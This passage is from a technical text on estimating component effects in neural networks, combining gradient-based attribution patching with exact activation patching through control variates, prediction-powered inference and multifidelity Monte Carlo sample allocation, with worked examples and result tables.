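Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the exact effects across prompts, $s_g$ that of the gradient estimates, and $r$ the correlation between the two across prompts. Peherstorfer and colleagues give the variance for samples that are nested, meaning that the $n$ prompts are among the $N$:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{s^2}{n} + \left(\frac1n - \frac1N\right)\left(\beta^2 s_g^2 - 2\beta\, r\, s\, s_g\right).$$

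The first term is the variance of the exact mean alone. The gradients add noise of their own, which is the $\beta^2$ term, and cancel some of the noise in the exact mean, which is the term with the minus sign. Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the best coefficient,

$$\beta^* = \frac{r\,s}{s_g},$$

which is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts exact effects from gradient estimates. Substituting it back gives

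$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{s^2}{n}\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right) r^2\right).$$

The proportional gain depends only on the correlation and the sample sizes. If a gradient estimate is always a third of the exact effect, their correlation is 1 and the best coefficient is 3. Relevance patching could therefore serve as the low-compute measurement even where its scale is wrong.

This example uses $s = 0.5$, $n = 200$ and $N = 10{,}000$. If the component's mean effect is 1, the ratio of spread to mean is one half, about what Méloux and colleagues found for many connections in GPT-2 small. Exact runs alone give a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{200} = 0.035$. Adding the gradients reduces it to 0.016 if $r = 0.9$, but only to 0.031 if $r = 0.5$. The table extends the example to other correlations. Its third column uses a coefficient of 1 and assumes that gradients and exact effects have equal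 spread. The last column gives the number of exact prompts needed, without gradients, to reach the same standard error as the best coefficient.

| Correlation across prompts | Standard error, best coefficient | Standard error, coefficient of 1 | Equivalent number of exact prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 219 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 265 |
| 0.7 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 385 |
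| 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 970 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 5,063 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so it stays small until the correlation is high. Qian, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Multifidelity linear regression for scientific machine learning from scarce data*, note that engineers have used fast approximate models with correlations as low as 0.38. Used alone, a model with that correlation reduces the variance by at most 14%.

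Computing gradients on more prompts reduces the error only down to a limit. In *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues, 2018), the variance falls to $1 - r^2$ of its original value when the mean of the approximate quantity is known exactly. In the example with $r = 0.9$, that limit is a standard error of 0.0154, and gradients on 10,000 prompts already bring the standard error to 0.0161. Getting below 0.0154 requires more exact runs or a gradient estimate with a higher correlation.

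The example also shows why the method suits many components better than one. Computing gradients on 10,000 prompts takes about as much compute as 40,000 forward passes. For a single head with $r = 0.9$, the gradients replace only 770 exact runs, so they use far more compute than they save. But the same gradients cover every head, so if all 144 heads in GPT-2 small had that correlation, they would replace about 111,000 exact runs.

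### Why a coefficient of 1 can do harm

Adding the mean residual to the gradient mean is the obvious correction, and it is easy to assume that it can only help. It never introduces bias, but it can increase the variance. From the variance formula, a coefficient of 1 beats the exact mean alone only if

$$s_g^2 < 2\,r\,s\,s_g, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r > \frac{s_g}{2s}.$$

When the two spreads are equal, using a coefficient of 1 reduces the standard error only if the correlation exceeds 0.5. At $r = 0.3$ in the table, it gives a standard error of 0.042, which is worse than ignoring the gradients.

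Even when the correlation is high, the correction can increase the error. If gradients vary twice as much as exact effects, a coefficient of 1 helps only when $r > 1$, which is impossible. With $r = 0.9$, it raises the standard error from 0.035 to 0.042, entirely because of the difference in scale. The best coefficient, 0.45, accounts for that difference and lowers the standard error to 0.016.

*Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same issue in estimating averages over the text that a language model generates. It derives an equivalent condition and gives a counterexample to an earlier claim that one such estimator always has lower variance than plain sampling. In its experiments on training losses and divergences, however, the fixed coefficient reduced the variance in every configuration tested.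 The condition often holds in practice, but researchers have to check it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed it for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and many model predictions, such as predicted protein structures. The estimate is the average prediction over the large dataset minus the mean prediction error on the measured cases, which the paper calls the rectifier. This is the control-variate estimator with a coefficient of 1 when the predictions are gradient estimates and the measurements are exact effects.

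The idea is much older than its current name. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians call it the difference estimator. *Comment* (2008), a short piece on methods for missing data, calls the version with a fitted coefficient the regression estimator, and cites Cochran's work on survey sampling and Hammersley and Handscomb's 1964 work on Monte Carlo methods.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) introduced the tuned version, which estimates the coefficient from the data. A coefficient of 0 removes the predictions from the estimate, and a coefficient of 1 gives the original method. The paper's formula has an extra factor because it averages the predictions over cases without measurements, whereas $\bar g_N$ includes the measured prompts. With 200 measured prompts out of 10,000, the two coefficients differ by 2%, but the resulting estimates are identical.

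Some descriptions of the tuned method restrict the coefficient to between 0 and 1. This doesn't suit attribution patching, because the best coefficient is above 1 when gradients are consistently too small, and it can even be negative. In the earlier example of saturation, suppose the patch always lowers a key's score by 8. If the score starts at the level that gives an attention weight of 0.5, the true change in the weight is −0.50 and the gradient estimate is −2.00. If the score starts 4 higher, the true change is −0.96 and the estimate is −0.14. Across prompts between these two cases, larger effects go with smaller estimates. A negative correlation like this is as useful as a positive one if the coefficient can also be negative.

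Both versions of prediction-powered inference can also correct estimates of medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. A researcher could use them to estimate the median effect of a head, or how its effect changes with the number of words between two names.

**Estimating the coefficient in small samples.** In large samples, the tuned method is never worse than exact measurements alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this guarantee can fail in small samples, because the same few measurements are used to estimate both the average and the coefficient. For normally distributed data and an unlimited supply of predictions, tuning helps only if the absolute correlation is larger than $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of exact measurements. With 200 measurements the threshold is 0.07, which is hardly a restriction, but with 10 it is 0.35.

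Using the same data twice also introduces a small bias when the data are not normally distributed, and it makes the usual variance estimate too low. Cross-fitting avoids the bias by splitting the exact measurements into two halves, estimating the coefficient on each half, applying it to the other half, and averaging the two results. However, it raises the threshold to $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$ for normal data, which is 0.58 with 10 measurements.

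In practice, cross-fitting can require more measurements than these formulas predict. On a protein dataset where predictions and measurements had a correlation of 0.81, the normal approximation implies that cross-fitting should help with about 8 or more measurements, but Mani and colleagues found an improvement only with 20 or more. Patching may also require more measurements than predicted if a few prompts have very large effects, since those prompts can dominate the estimated slope.

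**Predictions fitted to the same data.** Prediction-powered inference also assumes that the predictor was not trained on the measurements used to correct it. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on house-price data. When they trained the predictor partly on the same measurements, nominal 90% intervals for the coefficient of income contained the true value only 51% of the time, compared with 89% when the training data were separate.

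Attribution patching satisfies this condition because it computes its estimates from the network's derivatives and fits nothing to exact effects. The problem returns if a researcher tries several approximate methods on the exact sample and keeps the one that matches best, or trains a surrogate on that sample. Cross-fitting also works here if the researcher chooses the method or trains the surrogate separately within each half.

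### The correlation that matters

The variance formula uses the correlation across prompts for a single component. Most published correlations between attribution patching and activation patching are across components, and the two kinds of correlation can be very different.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports a correlation of 0.946 between two sets of effects across the whole of GR00T N1.7, a robot-control model. Much of that agreement may come from differences between parts of the model. If an important layer has an effect of 5 and an unimportant one 0.1, even a crude estimate will usually put them in the right order and produce a high correlation.

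Suppose the gradient gets each of these averages right, but varies from prompt to prompt in a way unrelated to how the exact effect varies. The correlation across components is then close to 1, and the correlation across prompts is 0 for both. The gradients don't show whether the sampled prompts were typical, so they cannot make the exact average more precise.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the gradient is always half the exact effect for one head and always three times the exact effect for another. Its correlation with the exact effect across prompts is then 1 for each head, even though it badly distorts the comparison between heads. A low published correlation, like the 0.089 for π0.5, therefore doesn't rule out a useful control variate.

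The researcher can estimate the correlation between the gradient estimates and the exact effects from the prompts measured exactly. With 200 such prompts and roughly normal data, the standard error of the estimated correlation $r$ is about $(1 - r^2)/\sqrt{200}$, which is 0.01 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.05 for one of 0.5. A small pilot sample can therefore show which components have correlations high enough to make the gradient estimates worth using, before the researcher makes the remaining exact measurements.

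### An experiment on average effects

Zhang and colleagues tested a related correction on two Alibaba models, Qwen3-8B (1,152 attention heads) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (784). They used the indirect-object task, factual completion, and subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose the verb form that matches the subject.

For each combination of model and task, Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts, about 32 per prompt, choosing the heads with the largest gradient estimates on each prompt. They calculated the mean residual for every head with at least one exact measurement. They then computed gradient averages on 100 new prompts, added the mean residual for each measured head, left the other heads' averages unchanged, and compared the results with the exact averages.

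A second correction replaces the exact residuals with randomised estimates of curvature, computed from Hessian-vector products for every head on every calibration prompt. The table shows how each correction changed the mean absolute error relative to uncorrected gradient averages, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Model and task | Heads with exact measurements | Exact residuals | Curvature estimates |
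|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 145 of 1,152 | −75% | −46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual | 141 of 784 | −79% | −46% |
| Qwen3-8B, subject-verb agreement | 265 of 1,152 | −19% | −12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, subject-verb agreement | 217 of 784 | −25% | +1% |
| Qwen3-8B, indirect object | 121 of 1,152 | +5% | −33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, indirect object | 163 of 784 | +52% | −8% |

On factual completion, the exact residuals covered only 13% to 18% of the heads but removed at least three quarters of the error, because a few heads account for most of it. The improvements on subject-verb agreement were too uncertain to establish a benefit.

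Zhang and colleagues also estimated the average effects directly from the same 1,600 exact effects. In all six cases, the error was larger than with uncorrected gradients, and 5.8 to 14.9 times as large as with the residual correction. The residual correction clearly made better use of these measurements, but the ratios are larger than the gain a control variate would give in a random sample. Most heads had no exact measurements, so direct averaging had no data for them, while the residual correction could still use their gradients. The measured prompts were also those on which a head's estimated effect was large, which distorts an average of effects more than an average of residuals.

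The correction requires the researcher to make calibration measurements before analysing any new prompts. Where the correction reduced the error, Zhang and colleagues projected that the benefit would outweigh the computation spent on these measurements after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For an analysis of 100 prompts, verification alone was better in every case.

A correction can also increase the error, as it did by 52% on the indirect-object task. Adding a correction $c$ to an average whose true residual is $e$ reduces the error only if $c$ has the same sign as $e$ and is less than twice as large. If a head's mean residual is 0.1 over all prompts but 0.3 on the measured prompts, the correction changes the error from 0.1 to 0.2 in the opposite direction.

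Zhang and colleagues consider selection bias of this kind a likely explanation. The curvature estimates support this explanation because they covered all heads and prompts equally and reduced the error on the same task, even though they estimated the residual less accurately. Differences between the calibration prompts and the new ones could also have contributed, since the indirect-object set included prompts with altered templates and names.

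### Why the prompts have to be random

The proof that the bias cancels requires the measured prompts to represent the full set. If a researcher measures a head only on prompts where its gradient estimate is large, the mean residual estimates the average error on those prompts, not the full set. Measuring more prompts under the same rule makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the selection bias.

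Any rule that selects components separately on each prompt also selects which prompts are used to correct each component. For example, if the rule chooses the top 32 heads on each prompt, a head that makes the list on 11 of 50 prompts gets its correction from only those 11, which are the prompts on which its estimate ranked highest.

In many applications of prediction-powered inference, researchers can't be sure that the measured cases are representative. Song and colleagues describe this assumption as largely untestable and recommend justifying it through the design of the study. This is easier when patching a network, because the researcher can measure any prompt. Shuffling the prompts and measuring the first $n$ satisfies the assumption by design. Without shuffling, the first $n$ may not be representative, since many datasets group prompts by template.

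Random sampling doesn't have to mean equal probabilities. If prompts with large gradient estimates probably have large residuals, it makes sense to measure them more often and to correct for this with weights. Let $\pi_p$ be the probability of measuring prompt $p$. Then

$$\hat\mu = \bar g_N + \frac1N \sum_{p \in \text{sample}} \frac{\Delta_p - g_p}{\pi_p}$$

is unbiased as long as every $\pi_p$ is known and greater than zero. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 prompts have large estimates. A researcher could measure each of these with probability 0.2 and each of the other 9,500 with probability 1/95, for about 100 exact runs in each group. A residual from the first group then gets a weight of 5, and one from the second a weight of 95.

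If a rule always selects the prompts with the largest estimates, weighting can't correct for the selection, because the other prompts have no chance of being chosen and their residuals are never measured. Choosing even a small share of the prompts at random avoids this, although very small selection probabilities lead to large weights and high variance.

Selection that depends on the exact effects themselves is worse. Song and colleagues simulated this with their housing data by making expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to enter the measured sample. Every method they tried gave biased results, including the one that ignored the predictions, and the bias generally grew as the selection became stronger. A researcher would make the same mistake by discarding exact runs whose results looked odd. Researchers can exclude prompts that the model answers wrongly if they apply the rule to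 all $N$ prompts, and the estimate is then for the average effect over correctly answered prompts. If they apply the rule only to the exact sample, the two gradient means are averages over different populations, and the bias in the gradient estimates no longer cancels.

Choosing components is safer than choosing prompts. A researcher can pick the 50 heads with the largest gradient averages and measure each on the same random prompts, and the estimate of each head's average effect over the $N$ prompts is still unbiased. This guarantee does not cover the heads left out, whose residuals may be quite different. It also fails if the researcher selects heads by their corrected estimates. If 1,000 heads had no effect and each estimate had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.035, the largest estimate would typically be about 0.11. A researcher who reports the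 top heads from such a list should measure them again on new random prompts.

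## Dividing a compute budget among measurements of different cost

A researcher using gradients as a control variate has to decide how many prompts to measure exactly and how many to cover with gradients alone. Multifidelity Monte Carlo, the form of the method that engineers use for simulations, has a formula for the split that minimizes variance. The formula requires only how much compute each measurement takes and how strongly it correlates with the exact effect.

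### The best split between exact runs and gradients

Let $c$ be the compute for one exact run and $w$ the compute for one gradient estimate, both for a single component. With the best coefficient, the variance formula from the previous section rearranges to

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = s^2\left(\frac{1-r^2}{n} + \frac{r^2}{N}\right).$$

More exact runs shrink the first term, the part of the variance that gradients can't explain. More gradient estimates shrink the second. For a fixed budget $cn + wN$, the sum is smallest when

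$$\frac{N}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{w}\cdot\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}}.$$

The variance is then a fraction

$$\left(\sqrt{1-r^2} + \sqrt{\frac{w}{c}\,r^2}\right)^2$$

of what the same budget would give if the researcher spent it all on exact runs.

With 1,000 components, measuring every component exactly takes 1,000 forward passes per prompt. One gradient computation covers them all and takes the equivalent of about four, so $w/c = 0.004$. If $r = 0.9$, the best ratio is about 33 gradient prompts for each exact one, and the variance is 24% of what exact measurement alone would give. A budget of 200,000 forward passes would be enough to measure every component exactly on 200 prompts. The best split uses exact measurement on 177 prompts and computes gradients on about 5,780, which takes 12% of the budget. The result is as precise as exact measurement alone on about 820 prompts.

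The table shows how the gain depends on the number of components that share each gradient computation. The second column gives $2\sqrt{w/c}/(1+w/c)$, the correlation above which combining gradient estimates with exact runs beats exact runs alone.

| Components sharing a gradient | Lowest useful correlation | Gradient prompts per exact prompt, $r=0.9$ | Variance ratio, $r=0.9$ | Variance ratio, $r=0.5$ |
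|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 3 | 1.01 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 33 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 103 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

Beyond 1,000 components, gradients already take so little compute that reducing it further hardly matters. With $r = 0.9$, 19% of the variance would remain even if gradients took no compute at all.

The ratio doesn't have to be precise either. In the example with 1,000 components, using 16 or 65 gradient prompts per exact prompt instead of 33 raises the variance by only about 5%.

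### Adding more levels

A researcher may have a third measurement that is more accurate than a gradient and cheaper than an exact run. Dai, Tchelepi and Tartakovsky (2026), in *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest*, restate the general solution. Number the measurements from the exact one downwards, with costs $c_1, \dots, c_k$ and correlations $1 = r_1 > r_2 > \dots > r_k$ with the exact effect. Let $d_i = r_i^2 - r_{i+1}^2$, with $r_{k+1} = 0$. This is the share of the variance that measurement $i$ explains and the next one down does not. The best numbers of prompts and the resulting variance ratio are

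$$\frac{n_i}{n_1} = \sqrt{\frac{c_1 d_i}{c_i d_1}}, \qquad \left(\sum_{i=1}^k \sqrt{\frac{c_i d_i}{c_1}}\right)^2.$$

The formulas hold only if they assign at least as many prompts to a measurement that takes less compute as to one that takes more. Dai and colleagues therefore try different subsets of the measurements and keep the one with the lowest predicted error. They always include the subset that contains only exact runs.

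In the earlier example, adding a middle measurement that takes 5% of the compute of an exact run and has a correlation of 0.97 lowers the variance ratio from 0.24 to 0.15. The best design then uses about 7 middle measurements and 59 gradients for each exact run. If the middle measurement took half the compute of an exact run, adding it would raise the ratio to 0.31, so the researcher would do better without it. The break-even point is about 28% of the compute of an exact run.

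Several families of estimators extend this idea, and they differ in which prompts the measurements share and how the estimator weights them.

**Multilevel Monte Carlo** is designed for simulations that differ in one setting, such as grid spacing. It averages the coarsest model's output over many samples, then adds the average difference between each model and the next finer one, using a separate set of samples for each difference. If neighbouring models nearly agree, the differences vary little and need few samples. Peherstorfer and colleagues explain that such methods commonly allocate samples using the rates at which error and compute change along the hierarchy, which may describe a mixed collection of models poorly. Multilevel Monte Carlo can also increase the variance because every coefficient is 1, as explained in the previous section. *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested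 Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (Rex and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which it did worse than high-fidelity sampling because one output was negatively correlated with its low-fidelity counterpart.

**Multifidelity Monte Carlo** fits the coefficients and accepts any mix of models. Its samples are nested, so every prompt with an exact measurement also has all the approximate ones. But it uses the third measurement only to improve the estimated mean of the second. Gorodetsky and colleagues proved that, because of this, neither method can reduce the variance further than one approximate model whose mean is known exactly, however many approximate models it uses.

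**Approximate control variates** remove that limit by comparing each approximate measurement's average on the exact prompts with its average on a larger set. Each measurement can explain variation in the exact sample that the others do not. Suppose two approximate measurements each have a correlation of 0.8 with the exact effect but only 0.5 with each other. Either one alone can reduce the variance to 36% of its original value at best, while the two together can reduce it to 15%. Attribution patching and relevance patching might make such a pair, since they take similar compute and handle nonlinear steps differently.

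**Multilevel best linear unbiased estimators** let the researcher choose any groups of measurements and run each group on its own prompts. A regression then finds the weights that give the lowest variance for those groups and sample sizes. Choosing the sizes usually requires numerical optimisation, but Rex and Qian derived a formula for nested groups. It has the same form as the one above, except that $d_i$ becomes the variance that measurement $i$ explains beyond what all the measurements requiring less compute explain together. In the example with two correlations of 0.8, if each approximate measurement takes 0.4% of the compute of an exact run, the formula gives a variance ratio of 0.21. Multifidelity Monte Carlo gives 0.42, because its formula treats the second approximate measurement as adding nothing.

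Nesting suits patching, because the researcher will usually compute gradients on every prompt anyway.

### Thousands of components at once

These formulas are for estimating one quantity, but a gradient computation covers every component, and each component has its own correlation. Dai and colleagues extend multifidelity Monte Carlo to many outputs by replacing the squared correlation with an effective correlation, the largest share of the total variance that the gradient estimates can remove. This share depends on how much freedom the coefficients have. The table applies their four options for the coefficients to 1,000 components. The block option assumes 20 blocks of 50 components, and each block might be a group of heads from neighbouring layers.

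| Type of coefficient | What corrects each component | Quantities to estimate | Pilot prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Its own gradient, with one coefficient for all components | 2 | No minimum from matrix inversion |
| Diagonal | Its own gradient, with its own coefficient | 2,000 | No minimum from matrix inversion |
| Block | All gradients in its block | About 75,000 | More than 50 |
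| Full | All 1,000 gradients | About 1.5 million | More than 1,000 |

If the covariances were known exactly, an option with more free coefficients would never do worse. One head's gradient might help predict another head's effect, and only the block and full options can use that information. However, estimating the coefficients accurately takes more prompts than the minimum in the last column, which is only enough to compute them. For most patching studies, the diagonal option, which fits each component separately, is the sensible default.

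Its effective correlation is an average of the components' squared correlations, weighted by variance, so a few components with high variance can dominate it. Suppose 10 heads have effects with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the other 990 have a standard deviation of 0.05 and a correlation of 0.95. The plain average of the squared correlations is 0.90, but the effective correlation is 0.38.

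There is an important difference between simulations and patching. One run of a simulation produces all its outputs, so they must share the same number of high-fidelity runs. An exact patching run measures one component, so the researcher can give each component a different number. Minimising the summed variance for a fixed budget then gives

$$n_i \propto s_i\sqrt{1-r_i^2},$$

where $n_i$, $s_i$ and $r_i$ now refer to component $i$. The exact runs go to components whose effects vary a lot in ways that gradients miss.

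With a budget of 200,000 forward passes for the 1,000 heads above, the best shared design measures every head on about 190 prompts. The best individual design measures each of the 10 variable heads on about 6,080 prompts and each of the others on about 110. Its summed variance is less than a tenth of the shared design's. Each head still needs a random sample of prompts.

### What the pilot sample costs

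The researcher has to estimate the correlations and spreads from a pilot sample, in which some prompts receive every type of measurement. In the earlier example, a pilot of 50 prompts takes about 50,000 forward passes, a quarter of the budget. If the researcher then discards the pilot measurements, the variance ratio rises from 0.24 to 0.32. Dai and colleagues used half their budget on the pilot in the baseline case of their first experiment.

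Keeping the pilot measurements in the final estimate avoids most of this waste. It brings back the small bias that cross-fitting avoids, but Dai and colleagues found that reusing the pilot measurements lowered the overall error.

A rough pilot is enough to choose the split. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the pilot estimate is 0.8, the researcher will use 21 gradient prompts per exact prompt instead of 33, which raises the variance by only 2%. Errors in the coefficients matter more, especially when there are many coefficients. Rex and Qian simulated the pressure of a fluid in a porous material at three grid resolutions. They estimated the covariances of up to 4,096 outputs from 200 pilot samples, too few to invert the covariance matrices reliably, and the combined estimator was barely better than high-fidelity sampling. After they discarded the least reliable directions in the matrices,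 its variance was at least 150 times lower across most of the material.

That comparison leaves out the pilot's computing time. The stated budget was one second, but the 200 pilot samples would take about 9.5 seconds at the reported running times. Running the high-fidelity model for all 10.5 seconds would reduce the variance of its estimate by a factor of about 11, so the advantage for a single use is about 14 rather than 150. The full advantage applies only if many later estimates reuse the same pilot, and a patching study of one behaviour in one model may have no later estimates.

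### Which measurements could be middle levels

A useful middle level must correlate with the exact effect better than the gradient does, or at least explain something the gradient misses. It must also take much less compute than an exact run. It can be systematically biased as long as it captures the right trends, as Chaudhuri and Willcox note in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026).

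The requirement that an approximation use less compute than the exact measurement rules out more methods in interpretability than in engineering. In engineering, the most accurate simulation is usually the slowest, so several coarser ones can meet the requirement. In a neural network, measuring one component's exact effect takes a single forward pass, while any method based on derivatives needs a forward and a backward pass. Such a method can save compute only by estimating the effects of many components at once.

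The second-order correction fails this test when the researcher computes it separately for each component. Zhang and Wang present it as the only second-order method practical for large models, based on a comparison with other derivative methods such as integrated gradients, which they estimate would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching the component is the more relevant alternative. Zhang and colleagues timed the correction and patching on Gemma-2-9B, and the table gives the results in seconds per layer.

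| Method | Neurons corrected or patched | Indirect object | Factual | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | None | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One-step correction | 256 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 18.8 |
| Integrated gradients, four points | 256 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Four-step correction | 256 | 131.5 | 131.6 | 132.0 |
| Activation patching | All 14,336 | 125.2 | 53.4 | 69.2 |

Applying the four-step correction to 256 neurons took longer than patching the whole layer on every task. Even the one-step correction took about 8 to 19 times as long per neuron as an exact measurement. On the indirect-object task, the three derivative corrections left a total error of about 1.3% of the summed effects. Patching the neurons with the largest estimates left slightly less error and took 2.6 seconds.

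Methods that share computation among components are better candidates for control variates. GradDrop, the part of AtP* that handles cancelling effects, requires an extra backward pass for each layer. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and 1,152 heads, the extra compute per head is about 6% of that of an exact run. GradDrop's results have no sign, but they can still serve as a control variate if they correlate with the exact effects.

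A researcher could also move all the components along their paths together and average the gradients at ten points. With 1,000 components, this would take about 3% as much compute per component as an exact run. The average would include interactions between components, so it wouldn't converge on the effect of patching one alone. A pilot could test whether it correlates with that effect better than a single gradient does.

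### Curvature probes shared by all components

The batched second-order correction mixes each component's curvature with its interactions with every other component. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with random signs. Let $G$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to how far each component has moved along its patch, so that $\tfrac12 G_{ii}$ is the correction for component $i$. They give each component a random sign $z_i$ of +1 or −1, compute the single Hessian-vector product $Gz$, and multiply each entry by its own sign:

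$$z_i \sum_j G_{ij} z_j = z_i^2\, G_{ii} + z_i \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\, G_{ij}.$$

The first term is the desired curvature, because $z_i^2 = 1$. The interaction terms are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average out over repeated probes. One probe gives an estimate for every component.

On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took 0.13 seconds, as long as about 15 exact measurements. Part of that gap comes from batching, since the exact measurements ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time. But one product covers all 1,152 heads, so it takes only about 1.3% as long per head as an exact measurement, which is low enough for a middle level.

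With $R$ probes, the variance of the estimate is $\sum_{j\neq i} G_{ij}^2 / R$, so each additional component adds noise to the estimates for all the others. On the indirect-object task, the noise from one probe was typically 5.8 times the size of a head's own curvature when Zhang and colleagues included 32 heads, and 77 times when they included all 1,152. With all 1,152 heads, reducing the noise to the size of the curvature on a single prompt would take about 6,000 probes, roughly 78 times as long as patching every head.

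Probes are more useful when their results are averaged over prompts. They are probably also more useful for heads with large curvature, which is easier to distinguish from noise. The curvature estimates in the previous section, which nearly halved the error in average effects on factual prompts, came from eight probes on each of 50 prompts. Zhang and colleagues also used the probes to predict which heads had large errors and should be patched exactly. At equal projected compute over 10,000 factual prompts, patching 128 heads per prompt chosen this way left 31% to 35% less error than patching the heads with the largest gradient estimates. With only 16 heads per prompt, choosing heads with probes left 5% to 17% more error.

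A probe could also serve as a second control variate alongside the gradient. It would have its own fitted coefficient, which would be near zero if the probe were mostly noise, so the main risk would be wasting compute on it.

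## Predicting the effects of components never measured exactly

A researcher usually has enough compute to measure only a few components exactly on a single prompt. With 256 exact runs for a layer of 14,336 neurons, 98% of the neurons have only a gradient estimate.

Random sampling helps less here than it did for averages over prompts. Exact runs on a random sample of neurons can correct the total effect of the layer without bias, but they don't reveal the residual of any particular neuron outside the sample. To correct that neuron's estimate, the researcher has to assume that its residual resembles the ones already measured. The methods below differ in how much resemblance they assume, and all of them fit the formula

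$$\hat\Delta_i = \rho\, g_i + \delta_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient estimate for component $i$. Attribution patching sets $\rho = 1$ and $\delta_i = 0$. A researcher can fit one scale factor $\rho$ for all components, add one shift $\delta$ to all of them, or let $\delta_i$ vary so that similar components get similar corrections.

### One scale factor

If every gradient estimate is too large by the same proportion, a single number repairs them all. The least-squares choice, from a set $S$ of measured components, is

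$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_{i\in S} g_i\Delta_i}{\sum_{i\in S} g_i^2}.$$

Suppose three components have estimates of 4, 2 and 1 and exact effects of 3, 1.6 and 0.7. The least-squares factor for scaling estimates to exact effects is 15.9/21 = 0.76, so an unmeasured component with an estimate of 0.8 gets a corrected estimate of 0.61.

Erramilli tested this correction on a small transformer trained on sequences from two hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose visible symbols depend on a hidden state. Each of the 32 components was one layer at one token position. Each exact measurement was the average change in the output over 256 sequences when several components were pushed at once. At the larger of two push sizes, the response levelled off and the gradients overpredicted it.

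The table gives the share of variance ($R^2$) that each method explained in interventions held out from fitting. The last column shows the results of a sparse regression that estimates a few large effects from the exact measurements, without the gradients.

| Size of push | Gradients, uncorrected | Factor from 8 measurements | From 16 | From 72 | Sparse regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.951 | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
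| 8 | 0.818 | 0.948 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

At the larger size, the factor removed 78% of the squared error in the gradient estimates, and eight measurements were enough to achieve most of this reduction. A factor fitted on other batches of sequences did almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.959.

The test was favourable. Four of the 32 components accounted for 98.4% of the summed squares of the effects, so $R^2$ depends almost entirely on those four, and a factor that fits them could be quite wrong for the other 28. The effects were also averaged over many sequences, and such averages are probably more regular than effects on one prompt.

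Earlier results suggest that multiplying the estimates by a single factor would help much less in some language-model settings. Rescaling doesn't change a correlation, so for the connections that Syed and colleagues studied, the corrected estimates would still explain only 27% of the variance. A positive factor also doesn't change the ranking of the unmeasured components, so the saturated attention weight described earlier, whose estimate was nearly 190 times too small, would remain near the bottom.

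### Calibration dimension

Some mismatches need more than one correction factor. If gradients overestimate the heads that promote the right name and underestimate those that push against it, each group needs its own factor. To measure how many corrections a problem needs, a researcher first fixes a sequence of increasingly flexible corrections and a tolerance no smaller than the measurement noise. Erramilli defines the problem's calibration dimension as the smallest number of fitted coefficients that brings the error on new interventions within that tolerance. It is zero if the gradients already predict well enough, one if a single factor is enough, and two in the example with two groups of heads.

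Fitting $r$ coefficients takes at least $r$ exact measurements, chosen so that together they determine every coefficient. Ten measurements of heads in one group, for example, can't determine the factor for the other group. The researcher also needs measurements held out from the fit, because a flexible correction can match the data used to fit it and still predict badly. If the error on the held-out measurements remains high with every correction in the sequence, more measurements won't help, and the researcher needs a different kind of correction.

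No set of factors can make a gradient map capture an interaction between components. Suppose the score is $a_1 a_2$ and both activations are zero. Changing either one alone does nothing, so both gradients are zero, and the predicted effects stay zero whatever factors multiply them. Yet changing both activations to 1 raises the score by 1. Even when the separate effects are not zero, a scaled gradient map predicts the effect of changing two components together by adding its separate predictions.

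GPT-2 small has a large interaction of this kind on the indirect-object task. Erramilli replaced the outputs of groups of heads with their average activations. Replacing three heads that copy the correct name to the output lowered the logit difference by 0.304, and replacing two heads that suppress copied names raised it by 2.270. Adding these effects gives a predicted rise of 1.966 for replacing both groups, but the measured rise was only 0.136, because the suppressing heads have little to suppress once the copying heads are replaced. In a separate test on subsets of heads, adding a product term for these two groups reduced the average prediction error from 0.386 to 0.259.

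Modelling interactions does not always improve predictions. In Qwen2.5-7B, Erramilli pushed the activations of eight layers along directions related to refusing harmful requests. An additive model with 20 fitted coefficients explained 98.3% of the variance across new interventions, and adding a product term for each of the 28 pairs of layers gave no detectable improvement.

Interactions between patches matter when a researcher adds up single-component effects to predict what will happen if a whole circuit is removed. They don't affect the individual effects that attribution patching estimates.

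### One shared shift

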